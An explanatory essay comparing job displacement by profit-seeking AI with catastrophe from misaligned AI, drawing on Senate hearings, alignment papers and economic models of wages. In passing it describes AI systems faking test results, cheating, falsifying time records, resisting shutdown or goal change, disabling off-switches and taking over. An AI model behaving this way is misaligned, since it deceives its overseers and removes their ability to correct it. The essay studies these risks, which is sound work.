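# Economic displacement by profit-maximising AI and catastrophe from misaligned AI: how the two risks differ and how they connect

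## Two ways advanced AI could go badly for people

Artificial intelligence could harm people on a very large scale in at least two ways. Profit-seeking firms may replace most human workers with AI, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. Or AI systems may pursue goals that nobody gave them, and take power from people or kill them in the process. The two risks have different causes and call for different remedies, but they can have similar outcomes, and people often talk about one when they mean the other.

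At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the session, read an old remark back to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman had called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records Blumenthal telling him, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and adding that jobs were his own biggest long-term nightmare. Altman did not correct him. He replied that GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, would automate some jobs away entirely, that the overall effect was hard to predict, and that the jobs of the future would be better. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators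 what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, but he did not mention extinction.

People on Twitter mocked Senator Blumenthal for thinking Altman was talking about job losses. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, blogging as jesswhittles, thought the mockery reasonable, since Altman had obviously meant AI killing everyone. But Whittlestone also wondered whether job losses and extinction are as separate as they sound. If AI did almost all the work, humans might become so irrelevant and powerless that they had little control over the resources they need to survive. Blumenthal may therefore have been right to worry about jobs, even if he misread Altman.

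### The terms

Displacement is the replacement of human workers by AI in tasks they were paid to do. It happens task by task and firm by firm, and a displaced worker may well find other work. Marginalisation of labour is a later and much larger change, in which human work as a whole earns a small and shrinking part of income and workers have little bargaining power. Economists track this with the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to the owners of capital such as machines, buildings and software. Plenty of displacement can happen while the labour share holds steady, so long as new jobs keep appearing and pay well. Altman told the senators to expect such jobs, based on earlier technological revolutions. Marcus granted that new professions had always appeared in the past, but thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about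 as capable as people in every area, would eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs. He said nobody knew whether that would take ten years or a hundred.

A misaligned AI system pursues something other than what its developer or operator intended. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power and humans can no longer take it back. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future, which need not kill anybody. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome from extinction and the collapse of civilisation, and allow that it could happen while people stay alive and even prosper.

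The AI systems of late 2026 are strongest at work that a computer can check, such as coding. In tests of such work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, the length of task that the best models can finish has doubled about every four months (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The systems are weaker at work that takes judgement, and METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed for them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it sets for employees.

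### Cause and severity

The labels "economic" and "catastrophic", often used to sort AI risks, describe different things: the cause of a harm and its severity. Many people also assume that economic harm is slow and catastrophe is sudden. A single pair of labels cannot distinguish risks by cause, severity and speed all at once.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, classifies risks separately by cause and by severity. The causes are misuse (people use AI to do harm), misalignment, and systemic risk, which arises when AI becomes part of large social systems and produces effects that no single actor intended. Severity ranges from harm to individuals and localities, through catastrophes that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, to existential catastrophes, which do not. The chapter lists mass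 unemployment as a systemic risk and also as an example of a possible catastrophe, because it could destabilise whole economies.

A simpler version of their scheme, with two causes and two levels of severity, is enough to explain the confusion at the hearing.

| | Cause: market incentives | Cause: an AI system's own wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harm people can recover from | A round of layoffs | A coding agent that fakes a test result |
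| Permanent harm | Permanent human powerlessness through markets | An AI takeover |

Suppose an insurer buys an AI system that handles claims correctly, then lets 400 people go. The loss is serious for them, but they can look for other work, and a government can tax the insurer or pay for retraining.

The coding agent does less damage. A programmer asks it to fix a bug and test the fix, and it reports a passed test that it never ran. It pursued the appearance of working code instead of the working code the programmer wanted. Cheating of some kind is well documented. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR used an AI monitor to review the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The review also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose to hide its abilities, so the cheating was misbehaviour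 on particular tasks, with no sign of a larger plan.

Markets could leave people permanently powerless if layoffs like the insurer's continued until hardly any employer needed people. Most people would lose their wages and the leverage that comes from being needed, even if every AI system obeyed its owner throughout. Researchers use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a wider process in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation. An AI takeover could leave people just as powerless, but the AI systems would be acting against the wishes of everyone who built or ran them.

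Arguments about "jobs or extinction" usually compare layoffs driven by market incentives with a takeover by misaligned AI. The two differ in both cause and severity, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. The people who laughed at Blumenthal were assuming that market incentives produce only harm that people can recover from. They may be right, but that assumption needs an argument, because it concerns how economies and governments would behave under conditions that have never existed.

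The opposite mistake is to treat small harms as proof of large ones, such as taking layoffs as proof that people will lose all economic power, or a coding agent's cheating as proof that an AI takeover is coming. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any way to recover each need a separate explanation. Anyone predicting that people will become permanently powerless would therefore need to explain why voters, courts and unions would all fail to reverse the change while they still could.

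### Speed

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a fast, "decisive" route to existential catastrophe with a slow, "accumulative" one. On the decisive route, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event. The paper's main example is an old thought experiment about a superintelligent system (one more capable than any human) whose makers tell it to produce paperclips. The system acquires computers, factories and energy because they help it make more paperclips. Each gain makes the next one easier, and soon nobody can stop it. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until some event triggers a collapse from which society cannot recover.

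Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040, and job loss is one part of it. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared. Universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, has fallen short because companies resisted the necessary taxes. The richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. She chose these figures for the story, not as forecasts. Meanwhile, manipulation, surveillance and insecure household devices have worn away people's trust in institutions and each other. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Unemployment contributes indirectly to this catastrophe, by helping to leave society unable to cope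 with the blackout.

The distinction is useful, but it ties speed to cause more closely than necessary. Kasirzadeh's decisive route starts from one misaligned superintelligence, and her accumulative route from many AI systems with local effects. But misaligned systems could also gain influence slowly, and firms could lay off workers within a few years. Her accumulative route also ends in a crash, while people might permanently lose power through markets without one. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a process closer to that, in which people hand important decisions to AI and gradually lose influence until they have no realistic way to regain it.

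Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios such as Kasirzadeh's show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for partial recoveries and makes the decline of self-correction part of her mechanism. But he has a point about organised resistance. People who lose their jobs can still vote and protest, so a scenario in which nearly 40 per cent of jobs disappear should include what those people do in the years before the catastrophe.

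Kasirzadeh answers a related objection, that earlier civilisations collapsed without taking humanity with them. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the spread of COVID-19. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can travel quickly, but most of the world's economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent.

### What kind of cause a market is

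Market incentives could cause a catastrophe even if nobody in the market wants one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) explain how in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts at the time mostly divided AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which people use a system unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, in which a technology changes people's environment and incentives in ways that lead to harm, even though it works as intended and nobody obviously misuses it. They cite the First World War as an example. On one prominent reading, Europe's railways worked as designed, but their interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped bring about a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons.

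Zwetsloot and Dafoe include labour displacement among their examples of structural risk, because AI may make it increasingly attractive to substitute capital for labour. By their test, a risk is structural if changing the behaviour of one person or firm would not remove it. A more careful engineer might have prevented a particular accident, but if one insurer refuses to automate, its competitors can still do so and undercut it, and its claims handlers may lose their jobs anyway. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it is more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

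Some people dislike the word "structural". In the discussion under the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that it sounds as if no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. That would be too generous to an employer who automates carelessly, or to a legislature that sees the problem and does nothing. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe are asking which intervention would reduce the harm, and we can give a structural answer while still blaming specific people or organisations.

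Their categories do not exactly match the table's columns. Misaligned AI falls under accident, but that category also includes failures that involve no wrong goal, such as a self-driving car mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow. The table has no column for misuse, such as a small group deliberately using AI to seize a government, because neither a layoff nor a takeover by misaligned AI requires a person who wants to do harm.

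Definitions of misalignment can also blur the distinction between the two risks. Grey and Segerie, in their summary, describe misalignment as the pursuit of outcomes that conflict with human values, "irrespective of developer intentions". Under that definition, a system that obeys its owner and puts thousands of people out of work might count as misaligned. It is clearer to define misalignment relative to what the developer or operator intended (direct alignment) and to treat agreement with the interests of everyone affected (social alignment) separately.

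Even if the two risks are defined carefully, the commercial pressure that drives economic displacement can also make a catastrophe from misaligned AI more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Similar pressure could lead a company to release an AI system before anyone had checked what goals it had learned.

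An economist can model how firms choose between workers and machines while assuming that every machine does what its owner wants. That assumption seems harmless in a forecast of next year's layoffs in insurance, but less so in a claim about who will hold power in fifty years, when AI systems might run most of the economy and their obedience would matter a great deal. When can an analysis of AI and work consider only market forces, and when does it have to account for misaligned AI?

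## Whose goals a profit-maximising AI serves

An analysis that leaves out misaligned AI assumes that every system does what somebody wants, and the outcome depends a lot on who that is. The insurer's claims software did what the insurer wanted, which didn't benefit the 400 claims handlers who lost their jobs.

### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how this affects other people. It is socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of society as a whole, counting the interests of everyone it affects. They use "operator" to mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system, although in practice these may be different companies.

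Direct alignment can fail because operators misjudge what they want, because they convey it badly, or because the system turns a well-conveyed goal into the wrong actions. In one of the paper's examples, a developer called Ted wants an unbiased system for screening job applicants, so he leaves race out of its data. The system still infers race from names, addresses and places of education, and makes biased choices.

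*Aligned with Whom?* describes another developer, Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. It succeeds, but it also makes users more politically polarised. In one version of the story, Mark is dismayed because he set too narrow a goal and got something he never wanted, so direct alignment has failed. In the other, he finds out and carries on. The system is then serving him while harming everyone else, and only social alignment has failed. The software does the same thing in both versions, so inspecting its behaviour can't distinguish them. The difference is whether the operator, if shown plainly what the system was about to do, would have told it to go ahead.

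Social alignment is harder to judge. It depends on externalities, which Korinek and Balwit define as effects on people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated. Job losses count as an externality if too few new jobs appear, because weaker demand for workers lowers wages across the economy. But a system can impose externalities and still be socially aligned if the balance of benefit and harm is the one society would choose.

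Whether a system benefits society can depend on whether the workers it replaces find other jobs, as some invented figures show. Suppose the 400 claims handlers earned a total of $20 million a year, and the software that replaced them uses $5 million of computing a year. The insurer gains $15 million a year. If all the handlers find other work worth $20 million, society also gains $15 million, because the claims still get handled and the $20 million of new output exceeds the computing bill by that amount. If none of them finds work, society is $5 million worse off, because it gets the same claims handled as before but uses the extra computing. The insurer gains $15 million in both cases, so it has the same reason to buy the software.

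These sums ignore who gets the money. A fall in wages is a loss to workers and a gain to employers, so it largely cancels out of the total. It counts heavily under a Rawlsian standard (after the philosopher John Rawls), under which a society is only as well off as its worst-off member. People disagree about which standard to use. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that no method short of dictatorship can reliably combine individual preferences into one complete and consistent ranking. Korinek and Balwit therefore call a system socially misaligned only if it goes against choices on which people generally agree. That definition often gives no clear answer about a single round of layoffs. But they expect almost everyone to reject a superhuman system that displaced all human labour with nothing in place to keep people alive, so such a system would be socially misaligned.

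### Tools and agents

"Profit-maximising AI" can mean two things. The insurer's claims software is a tool. The board that decided to buy it is seeking profit, but the software only sorts claims. A firm could instead give an AI system a budget, tell it to raise profit, and let it choose how. That system would be an agent with profit as its goal.

A tool with no goals can cause displacement just by working. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the lawyer and programmer Butterick retells the political theorist Langdon Winner's account of the mechanical tomato harvester, which engineers at the University of California, Davis, developed in the 1950s. The harvester was productive but expensive, and growers who couldn't afford it couldn't compete. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs were lost.

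An agent can displace workers too, but it also has discretion. Korinek and Balwit point out that delegation always involves a trade-off, because an agent needs some freedom to use its own judgement to be of much use, but the same freedom lets it do damage if its goals are wrong. A misaligned claims tool pays the wrong claims, while a misaligned agent with a budget can spend it on something else. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, the economist Pinter (2026) models this problem as an agent diverting computing capacity from the work its owner intended to an unauthorised task.

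Firms may hand over a great deal of discretion to AI. In July 2023, two months after the hearing with Altman, the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified to the Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) expected fully automated online corporations "soon", in areas such as trading and lending, and thought they would gradually extend into the physical world through proxies. He also distinguished the two risks more carefully than participants in the May hearing had. He told the senators that general-purpose AI would rapidly eliminate many traditional jobs unless laws reserved some roles for humans. He called this issue crucially important but treated it as separate from the problem of control.

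### Why neither risk needs malice or sentience

The harvester shows that displacement can happen without ill will from machines or people, since each grower who bought one was trying to stay in business. Butterick compares the process to the Colorado River carving the Grand Canyon, which didn't require the river to be sentient or to care about the dirt it carried away.

Stuart Russell told the Senate that "competence is the problem" with misaligned AI, just as it is for a human chess player who loses to a better program, which doesn't need to dislike its opponent to win. He has spent years rejecting the common assumption that a catastrophe would require a machine to wake up and turn on its makers. In a New York Times article excerpted in The Lowdown Blog's *Stuart Russell reports in the New York Times* (2019), he wrote that the problem is not a humanoid robot that becomes conscious and decides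 to hate humans.

The argument for why a competent system might be dangerous goes back to work by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave it a careful form. Bostrom, a philosopher, first argues that intelligence and goals are independent: in principle, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A very capable system could therefore have a goal as pointless as calculating digits of pi. He then argues that very different goals lead to similar intermediate ones. Applied to an agent whose owner has told it to maximise an online shop's profit over ten years, the reasoning runs like this:

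1. The agent compares possible plans by how much profit each is likely to produce.
2. Money, computing power and better technology make more plans possible, so plans that begin by acquiring them tend to come out ahead.
3. If someone switches the agent off in year two, it earns nothing in years three to ten. Plans in which it keeps running therefore tend to come out ahead as well.
4. The same applies if someone replaces its goal. An agent that no longer pursues profit will probably make less of it, so by its present goal, keeping that goal is the better plan.
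5. People can switch the agent off, change its goal or take back its resources. If it is able to stop them at little cost, plans that include stopping them do better still.

Steps two to five would apply almost as well if the AI's goal were to compute digits of pi instead of making a profit. Russell makes the same point in his book *Human Compatible* with a robot whose only job is to fetch the coffee. *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, a LessWrong post about the book, explains that the robot can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off, so staying on becomes part of the job, and the surest way to stay on is to disable the off-switch.

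The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because the steps only give an agent reasons to act in a certain way, and other reasons can outweigh them. Bostrom allows that an agent without easy ways to gather resources may not try to gather them, that an agent among rivals of similar power faces strategic complications nobody fully understands, and that an agent may change its own goals so that others will trust it. Step five also requires abilities that an agent running a shop may never have.

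Another philosopher, Gallow, used decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* to check how much follows if an agent's desires are picked at random. Gallow found a bias towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom predicted, and one towards choices that leave less to chance. But Gallow concluded that we should not give better than even odds that such an agent would seek to survive or acquire resources. This seriously weakens the claim that almost any goal leads to power-seeking. It is less reassuring about profit-maximising agents, because firms don't pick goals at random, and acquiring resources is very nearly the goal of an agent that pursues profit.

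Economists sometimes introduce their work by contrasting it with science fiction. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, complains that fears of "malicious superintelligence and killer robots" have overshadowed the political and economic risks. Carvalho is right that perfectly obedient AI would leave open the question of who controls the people who control it. But Bostrom's and Russell's arguments still apply if an economist rules out malicious or sentient machines, since neither argument uses them. Ruling out misalignment is a much stronger assumption, because it requires that the operators of every system with real discretion know what they want and convey it properly, and that the systems carry it out, throughout the period being analysed.

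Butterick writes that the danger to liberal democracy requires no "malign actors or AI malfunction". He can reasonably set both aside, because he is arguing that AI could do political damage even when it works. But his argument gives us no reason to think that malfunction will be rare.

### Five hard cases

Definitions that work for Ted and Mark may break down when the operator is a company and the goal is profit.

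Suppose two petrol stations on the same road each buy pricing software and set it to maximise profit. Each program experiments with prices and finds that a cut brings extra customers for only a day before the other station matches it. Both settle on a high price, though the two stations have never communicated. The programs are directly aligned if the owners are happy with the result, as many would be. They are socially misaligned because drivers pay more and get nothing in return. *Aligned with Whom?* treats even fierce competition as socially aligned, despite the harm to rivals, if it is lawful and benefits consumers. Software that has learned to stop competing does not benefit consumers, but it may be lawful, since competition law has mostly dealt with agreements between people. Aligning the software more closely with its owners would not lower the price, so the remedy is a better law.

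Suppose a warehouse company gives a management agent a quarterly profit target, and the agent meets it by scheduling people to work through their legally required breaks and editing the time records. If the directors wanted lawful profit but never thought to say so, the agent is directly misaligned. They failed to convey part of their goal, which is an easy mistake because a human manager would not need to be told. The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan gave Prospect a similar example, in which a machine told to sell more IVF learns to encourage people to put off having children. Rahwan said it would take a villain to think of that, but the people who built the machine wouldn't even know it was happening.

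If the directors would have approved of the missed breaks, the agent is directly aligned and the company is simply breaking the law. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether the directors would have approved, since directors facing a fine have good reason to blame the machine. This is a good argument for Korinek and Balwit's proposal that society should impose some rules directly on AI systems as well as on their operators. A rule that no scheduling system may remove a legal break protects workers whatever the directors intended.

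Lobbying is harder to classify. An agent told to maximise a company's profit might calculate that a proposed tax on automation, meant to fund a basic income, would cost the company more than a campaign to defeat it, and so run the campaign. Companies already lobby against taxes, and most boards would approve, so the agent is directly aligned. Korinek and Balwit's standard doesn't settle whether it is socially aligned, because people disagree about redistribution. That seems to me an inadequate conclusion, since lobbying can change what society chooses, and it is hard to judge an attempt to shape society's preferences by a standard that relies on them. A campaign that deceived voters would fail the standard, because Korinek and Balwit count manipulation as an externality.

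The lobbying agent behaves much as Bostrom's argument predicts, by protecting its resources from people who want to take some of them. But it does so for its owner, and it stops if the owner calls off the campaign. An agent that also lobbied, without instructions, against a law allowing owners to shut agents down would be directly misaligned. It is disputed whether this kind of obedience is enough to keep ordinary people from losing power, because the owner may never call off the campaign.

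A company run by AI might also have no human beneficiary. Suppose a founder sets up an automated trading firm, instructs it to reinvest everything it earns, and dies without heirs, and the law lets the firm carry on. Its customers may be satisfied. It is still directly aligned in one sense, because it is doing what its developer intended, but nobody is left who could look at what it is about to do and tell it to stop. The test for direct alignment therefore can't be applied, and I would not count the firm as aligned. Russell accepted that a language model might properly act on human-like goals for people's benefit, "but not on its own behalf", and he listed becoming rich among the goals that would be problematic for a machine. Economic models that assume obedient AI cannot cover this firm, because they also assume an owner who gives the orders and receives the profit.

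In the remaining case, things might go wrong without any dramatic event. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", and that this could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". This is the first part of his alternative to the stereotype of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise, which he argued is probably mistaken. The LessWrong post *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarises the mechanism. Goals that are easy to measure are easier to pursue than those that are hard to measure, and the gap is much wider for machine learning than for people and institutions. As AI improves, it pursues the measurable goals well past the point where they matched what anyone wanted.

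The founders of a chain of care homes might want residents to be well looked after, but judge their management agent by inspection scores and profit. If the agent raises both while residents see fewer people and grow lonelier, it is directly misaligned, because it isn't providing the good care the founders wanted. If an investor who cares only about profit then buys the chain, the same agent becomes directly aligned. Christiano's story is therefore about misalignment whenever operators want more than they measure, which is most of the time, even though the harm is gradual and comes from ordinary business. A study of displacement that excluded only sudden takeovers would still have to address Christiano's story.

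The critique expresses doubt that the story is likely enough to worry about. This doubt has some merit, because organisations do notice when a measure misleads them, and they change it. The founders of the care homes, for example, could visit them. A catastrophe would require people across most of the economy to stop noticing that their measures mislead them, or to notice and be unable to act.

### Is capitalism the misaligned system?

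If AI can do this much harm while obeying its owner, the economy may be at fault. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on AI, expects rich people to use AI to replace workers, causing massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits. "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system," he said.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) quote this remark in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* and argue more broadly that aligning AI with human values requires first aligning the economic system with those values. Competition, profit and speed drive AI development, and they conflict with safety. They also think that developing artificial general intelligence in an economy devoted to endless growth would amount to training it to pursue exponential growth. Their remedies come from post-growth economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for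 wealthy countries. They would cap resource use, treat AI as a commons, and favour tools over agents.

Part of this fits the definitions well. Korinek and Balwit define an agent as anything that is usefully described as pursuing goals, including a business. A company that pursues profit in ways that harm the public is therefore socially misaligned in the same sense as Mark's recommendation system. The preference for tools also makes sense on both counts, since a tool has no discretion to misuse, but tools can still displace workers, as happened to those the tomato growers employed.

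An economy has no operator who gave it a goal, so capitalism can't be directly misaligned. It can only be socially misaligned, which means that firms harm other people, as they did with coal smoke long before computers. If "misaligned" covers coal smoke, layoffs and an agent that falsifies its owner's time records, the word no longer helps readers identify a particular danger or decide what to do about it. The remedies differ, since a tax on automation would not have fixed Ted's screening system and better training methods would not have saved the claims handlers' jobs. Even a public hospital in a post-growth economy could end up with a scheduling agent that had learned the wrong goal.

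Hinton treats the two risks separately. He blames capitalism for the unemployment he expects, but Russell's testimony quotes him as saying that developers should not scale AI up further until they understand whether they can control it. The worry about control would remain under any economic system.

O'Neill and colleagues are least convincing on how an economy's goals would get into a machine. Developers train AI systems to predict text, please human raters and pass tests, not to increase GDP. Competition surely affects which systems firms build and how carefully they check them, but this doesn't show that the systems take on the economy's goals. Their proposal to replace optimisation with satisficing, which means aiming for enough instead of the maximum, would also need care if applied to AI. Bostrom notes that even an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring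 resources to check and recheck its work, if doing so had no downside for it.

Firms' incentives can lead them to replace workers even where society would be better off if they did not. The insurer, for example, gained $15 million whether or not its claims handlers found other work. How far such incentives could displace workers across the economy depends on what AI costs, what people earn, and what work is left for them.

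## How the search for profit alone can push workers aside

The insurer in the earlier example paid its 400 claims handlers $50,000 a year each and replaced them with software that needs about $12,500 of computing to do one handler's work for a year. A profit-seeking firm will make such a switch whenever the computing and the work of fitting AI into the business together cost less than the wage. The larger cost can be fitting it in, because somebody has to connect the software to old databases, check its early decisions and settle the claims it can't. If this work cost $40,000 a year per handler, the software would cost more than the wage and the insurer would keep its staff.

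The same comparison limits what a handler can earn. If the software does the whole job equally well, the two are perfect substitutes, and no insurer will pay a handler more than the software and its upkeep cost. Handlers can earn more if they also do something the software can't, such as visiting a flooded house, because the insurer gets something extra for the higher wage.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the insurer's $12,500 would fall to less than $1,000 in a year. Integration costs are unlikely to fall as fast, since much of that work is getting people to change how they do things. The supply of chips is also limited. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on the best models, or billions on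 efficient open ones. If banks, laboratories and film studios all want the same chips, the insurer has to outbid them, which keeps the limit on wages higher than it would otherwise be.

### Wages when computing can do every job

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) works out what this limit would mean for a whole economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with computing, even if some of it would take too much computing to be worth automating.

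He divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, or at least not without the price of that work rising out of all proportion. His examples include producing energy, moving goods and doing science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows. Crafts and hospitality may be supplementary, and he suggests that academic economics may be too.

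As computing expands, it is eventually used for all the bottleneck work, because relying on a fixed number of people for any part of it would hold back everything else. People can still help with that work, but they contribute only the computing they save. In a competitive market, they therefore earn the value of the computing that would replace them. People who do supplementary work earn less than that, because otherwise AI would take over their jobs too.

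The labour share can fall even when nobody takes a pay cut, as an invented example shows. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, one unit of computing can replace each of them, and each unit produces $60,000 a year. The workers earn $60,000 each, or $6 million together. With 100 units of computing, total income is $12 million and the labour share is 50 per cent. With 9,900 units, total income is $600 million and the labour share is 1 per cent. Restrepo's own figures are far more extreme. He cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second, that all the world's computers manage about 10^21, and that they might one day reach 10^54.

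He also proves that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. The proof uses a thought experiment:

1. Suppose 1 per cent of workers, with a typical mix of skills, move to a zone without AI and go back to working as they did before.
2. Each of them produces as much there as before AGI, which is what they used to earn.
3. The main economy loses what they were adding to it, which is what they earn now.
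4. A competitive economy already arranges work so as to produce as much as possible, so the move can't increase total output. What these workers earn now must therefore be at least as much as they earned before.

This result applies to workers as a group, and some of them could lose badly. Restrepo finds that automation arrives gradually if computing is scarce, which gives people time to move to other tasks, but pay can drop suddenly if computing is plentiful and only the right algorithm is missing. Workers with a scarce skill lose the extra pay it earned them as soon as AI can do the last task that requires it.

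Pay has risen before while labour's share of income fell. Kausik (2026) estimates that the decline in the American labour share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in real wages between 1954 and 2019, because automation made the economy more productive. He also estimates that further automation should still raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries. So labour can become marginal without anyone becoming poorer. But workers in Restrepo's economy would have very little bargaining power. He points out that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, while in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

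### Models in which wages fall

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) reaches a gloomier result. It models work as a huge number of small tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine would need for each. Machines can do the tasks below a threshold that keeps rising. Production needs all the tasks, so automation helps workers at first. As machines make some tasks abundant, the tasks that only people can do become more valuable.

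Automation eventually hurts workers, possibly well before machines can do everything. Suppose the economy has enough machines to do three times as much work as its people. Once machines are capable of more than three-quarters of the tasks, there aren't enough machines to do all the tasks they could. Some people have to do the rest, and they earn only what a machine would earn for the same work. Since workers in the model are interchangeable, everyone's wage drops to that level. Building more machines makes people scarce again, so wages depend on whether investment in machines keeps up with automation.

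*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) summarises four scenarios for automation simulated by Korinek and Suh. If automation continues at a steady pace and some tasks always remain for people, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages rise with it. If machines can do every task within 20 years, growth reaches 18 per cent a year, but wages collapse before the 20 years are up. If machines reach that point in five years, wages start to collapse in the third year. In the remaining scenario, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of difficult tasks, and wages collapse and then recover as investment catches up.

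The next version of the model includes a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives a tenth of national income. Wages now peak after about ten years, even though automation is steady and people never run out of tasks that only they can do.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay by Matthew Barnett, gives a simpler argument that a fixed supply of land can push wages down. It models output as A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where A is the level of technology, L is labour (including AI that can replace workers), K is capital, W is land, and the exponents add up to one. If labour and capital both double while land stays fixed, output less than doubles, and the wage is multiplied by 2^(−c). With c at 0.1, each doubling cuts wages by about 7 per cent, unless better technology offsets the fall.

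Barnett thinks technology may well offset the downward pressure on wages for many years. But he argues that it can't do so forever, because productivity growth of even 1 per cent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years. Once technology could no longer offset the pressure, wages would have no natural floor. Before the Industrial Revolution, people died when wages fell below subsistence, and the resulting shortage of workers pushed wages back up. AI systems might need less energy than a person, so they could keep working at wages on which a person would starve.

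He guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100. His argument supports an eventual decline much better than the 20-year figure. If land's share of income is a tenth, labour and capital would have to grow a thousandfold to halve wages, even if technology did not improve. The 20-year figure assumes that AI will multiply faster than railways, factories and other physical capital, which is possible but depends on how quickly AI can help to build them.

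Restrepo acknowledges that his proof also fails when other resources are fixed, because it assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If workers in the AI-free zone also need land, they have to compete for it with firms that want it for data centres, and may not be able to afford their old way of working. Restrepo replies that wages and rents together would still rise, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But the rents go to those who own the land, so a farmhand who rents a flat could face both lower wages and higher rent.

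Wages could fall even if land weren't scarce. In a post called *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Trammell considers an economy where doubling all the people and machines would double output, so crowding isn't a problem. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, wages could settle at a high or a low level, and we can't determine which from theory alone. Trammell criticises Korinek and Suh for calculating a low level without any particular justification for their method. But wages could also fall because investors move their money. A builder is more productive with a crane. If fully automated factories offer a better return than cranes, investors will pay for fewer cranes, and builders will become less productive. Restrepo's model leaves out this possibility because it has no ordinary capital to move.

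Trammell considers the shortage of natural resources a weak force for now, since only a small part of income goes to their owners. In almost all these models, the labour share falls steeply under full automation. Their predictions about wages differ, depending on whether something workers need, such as land or tools, becomes scarce for them as AI expands. Low wages need not mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect living standards to rise sharply while wages collapse, because people also have income from other sources, though how much each person gets would depend on ownership and redistribution.

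### The layoff trap

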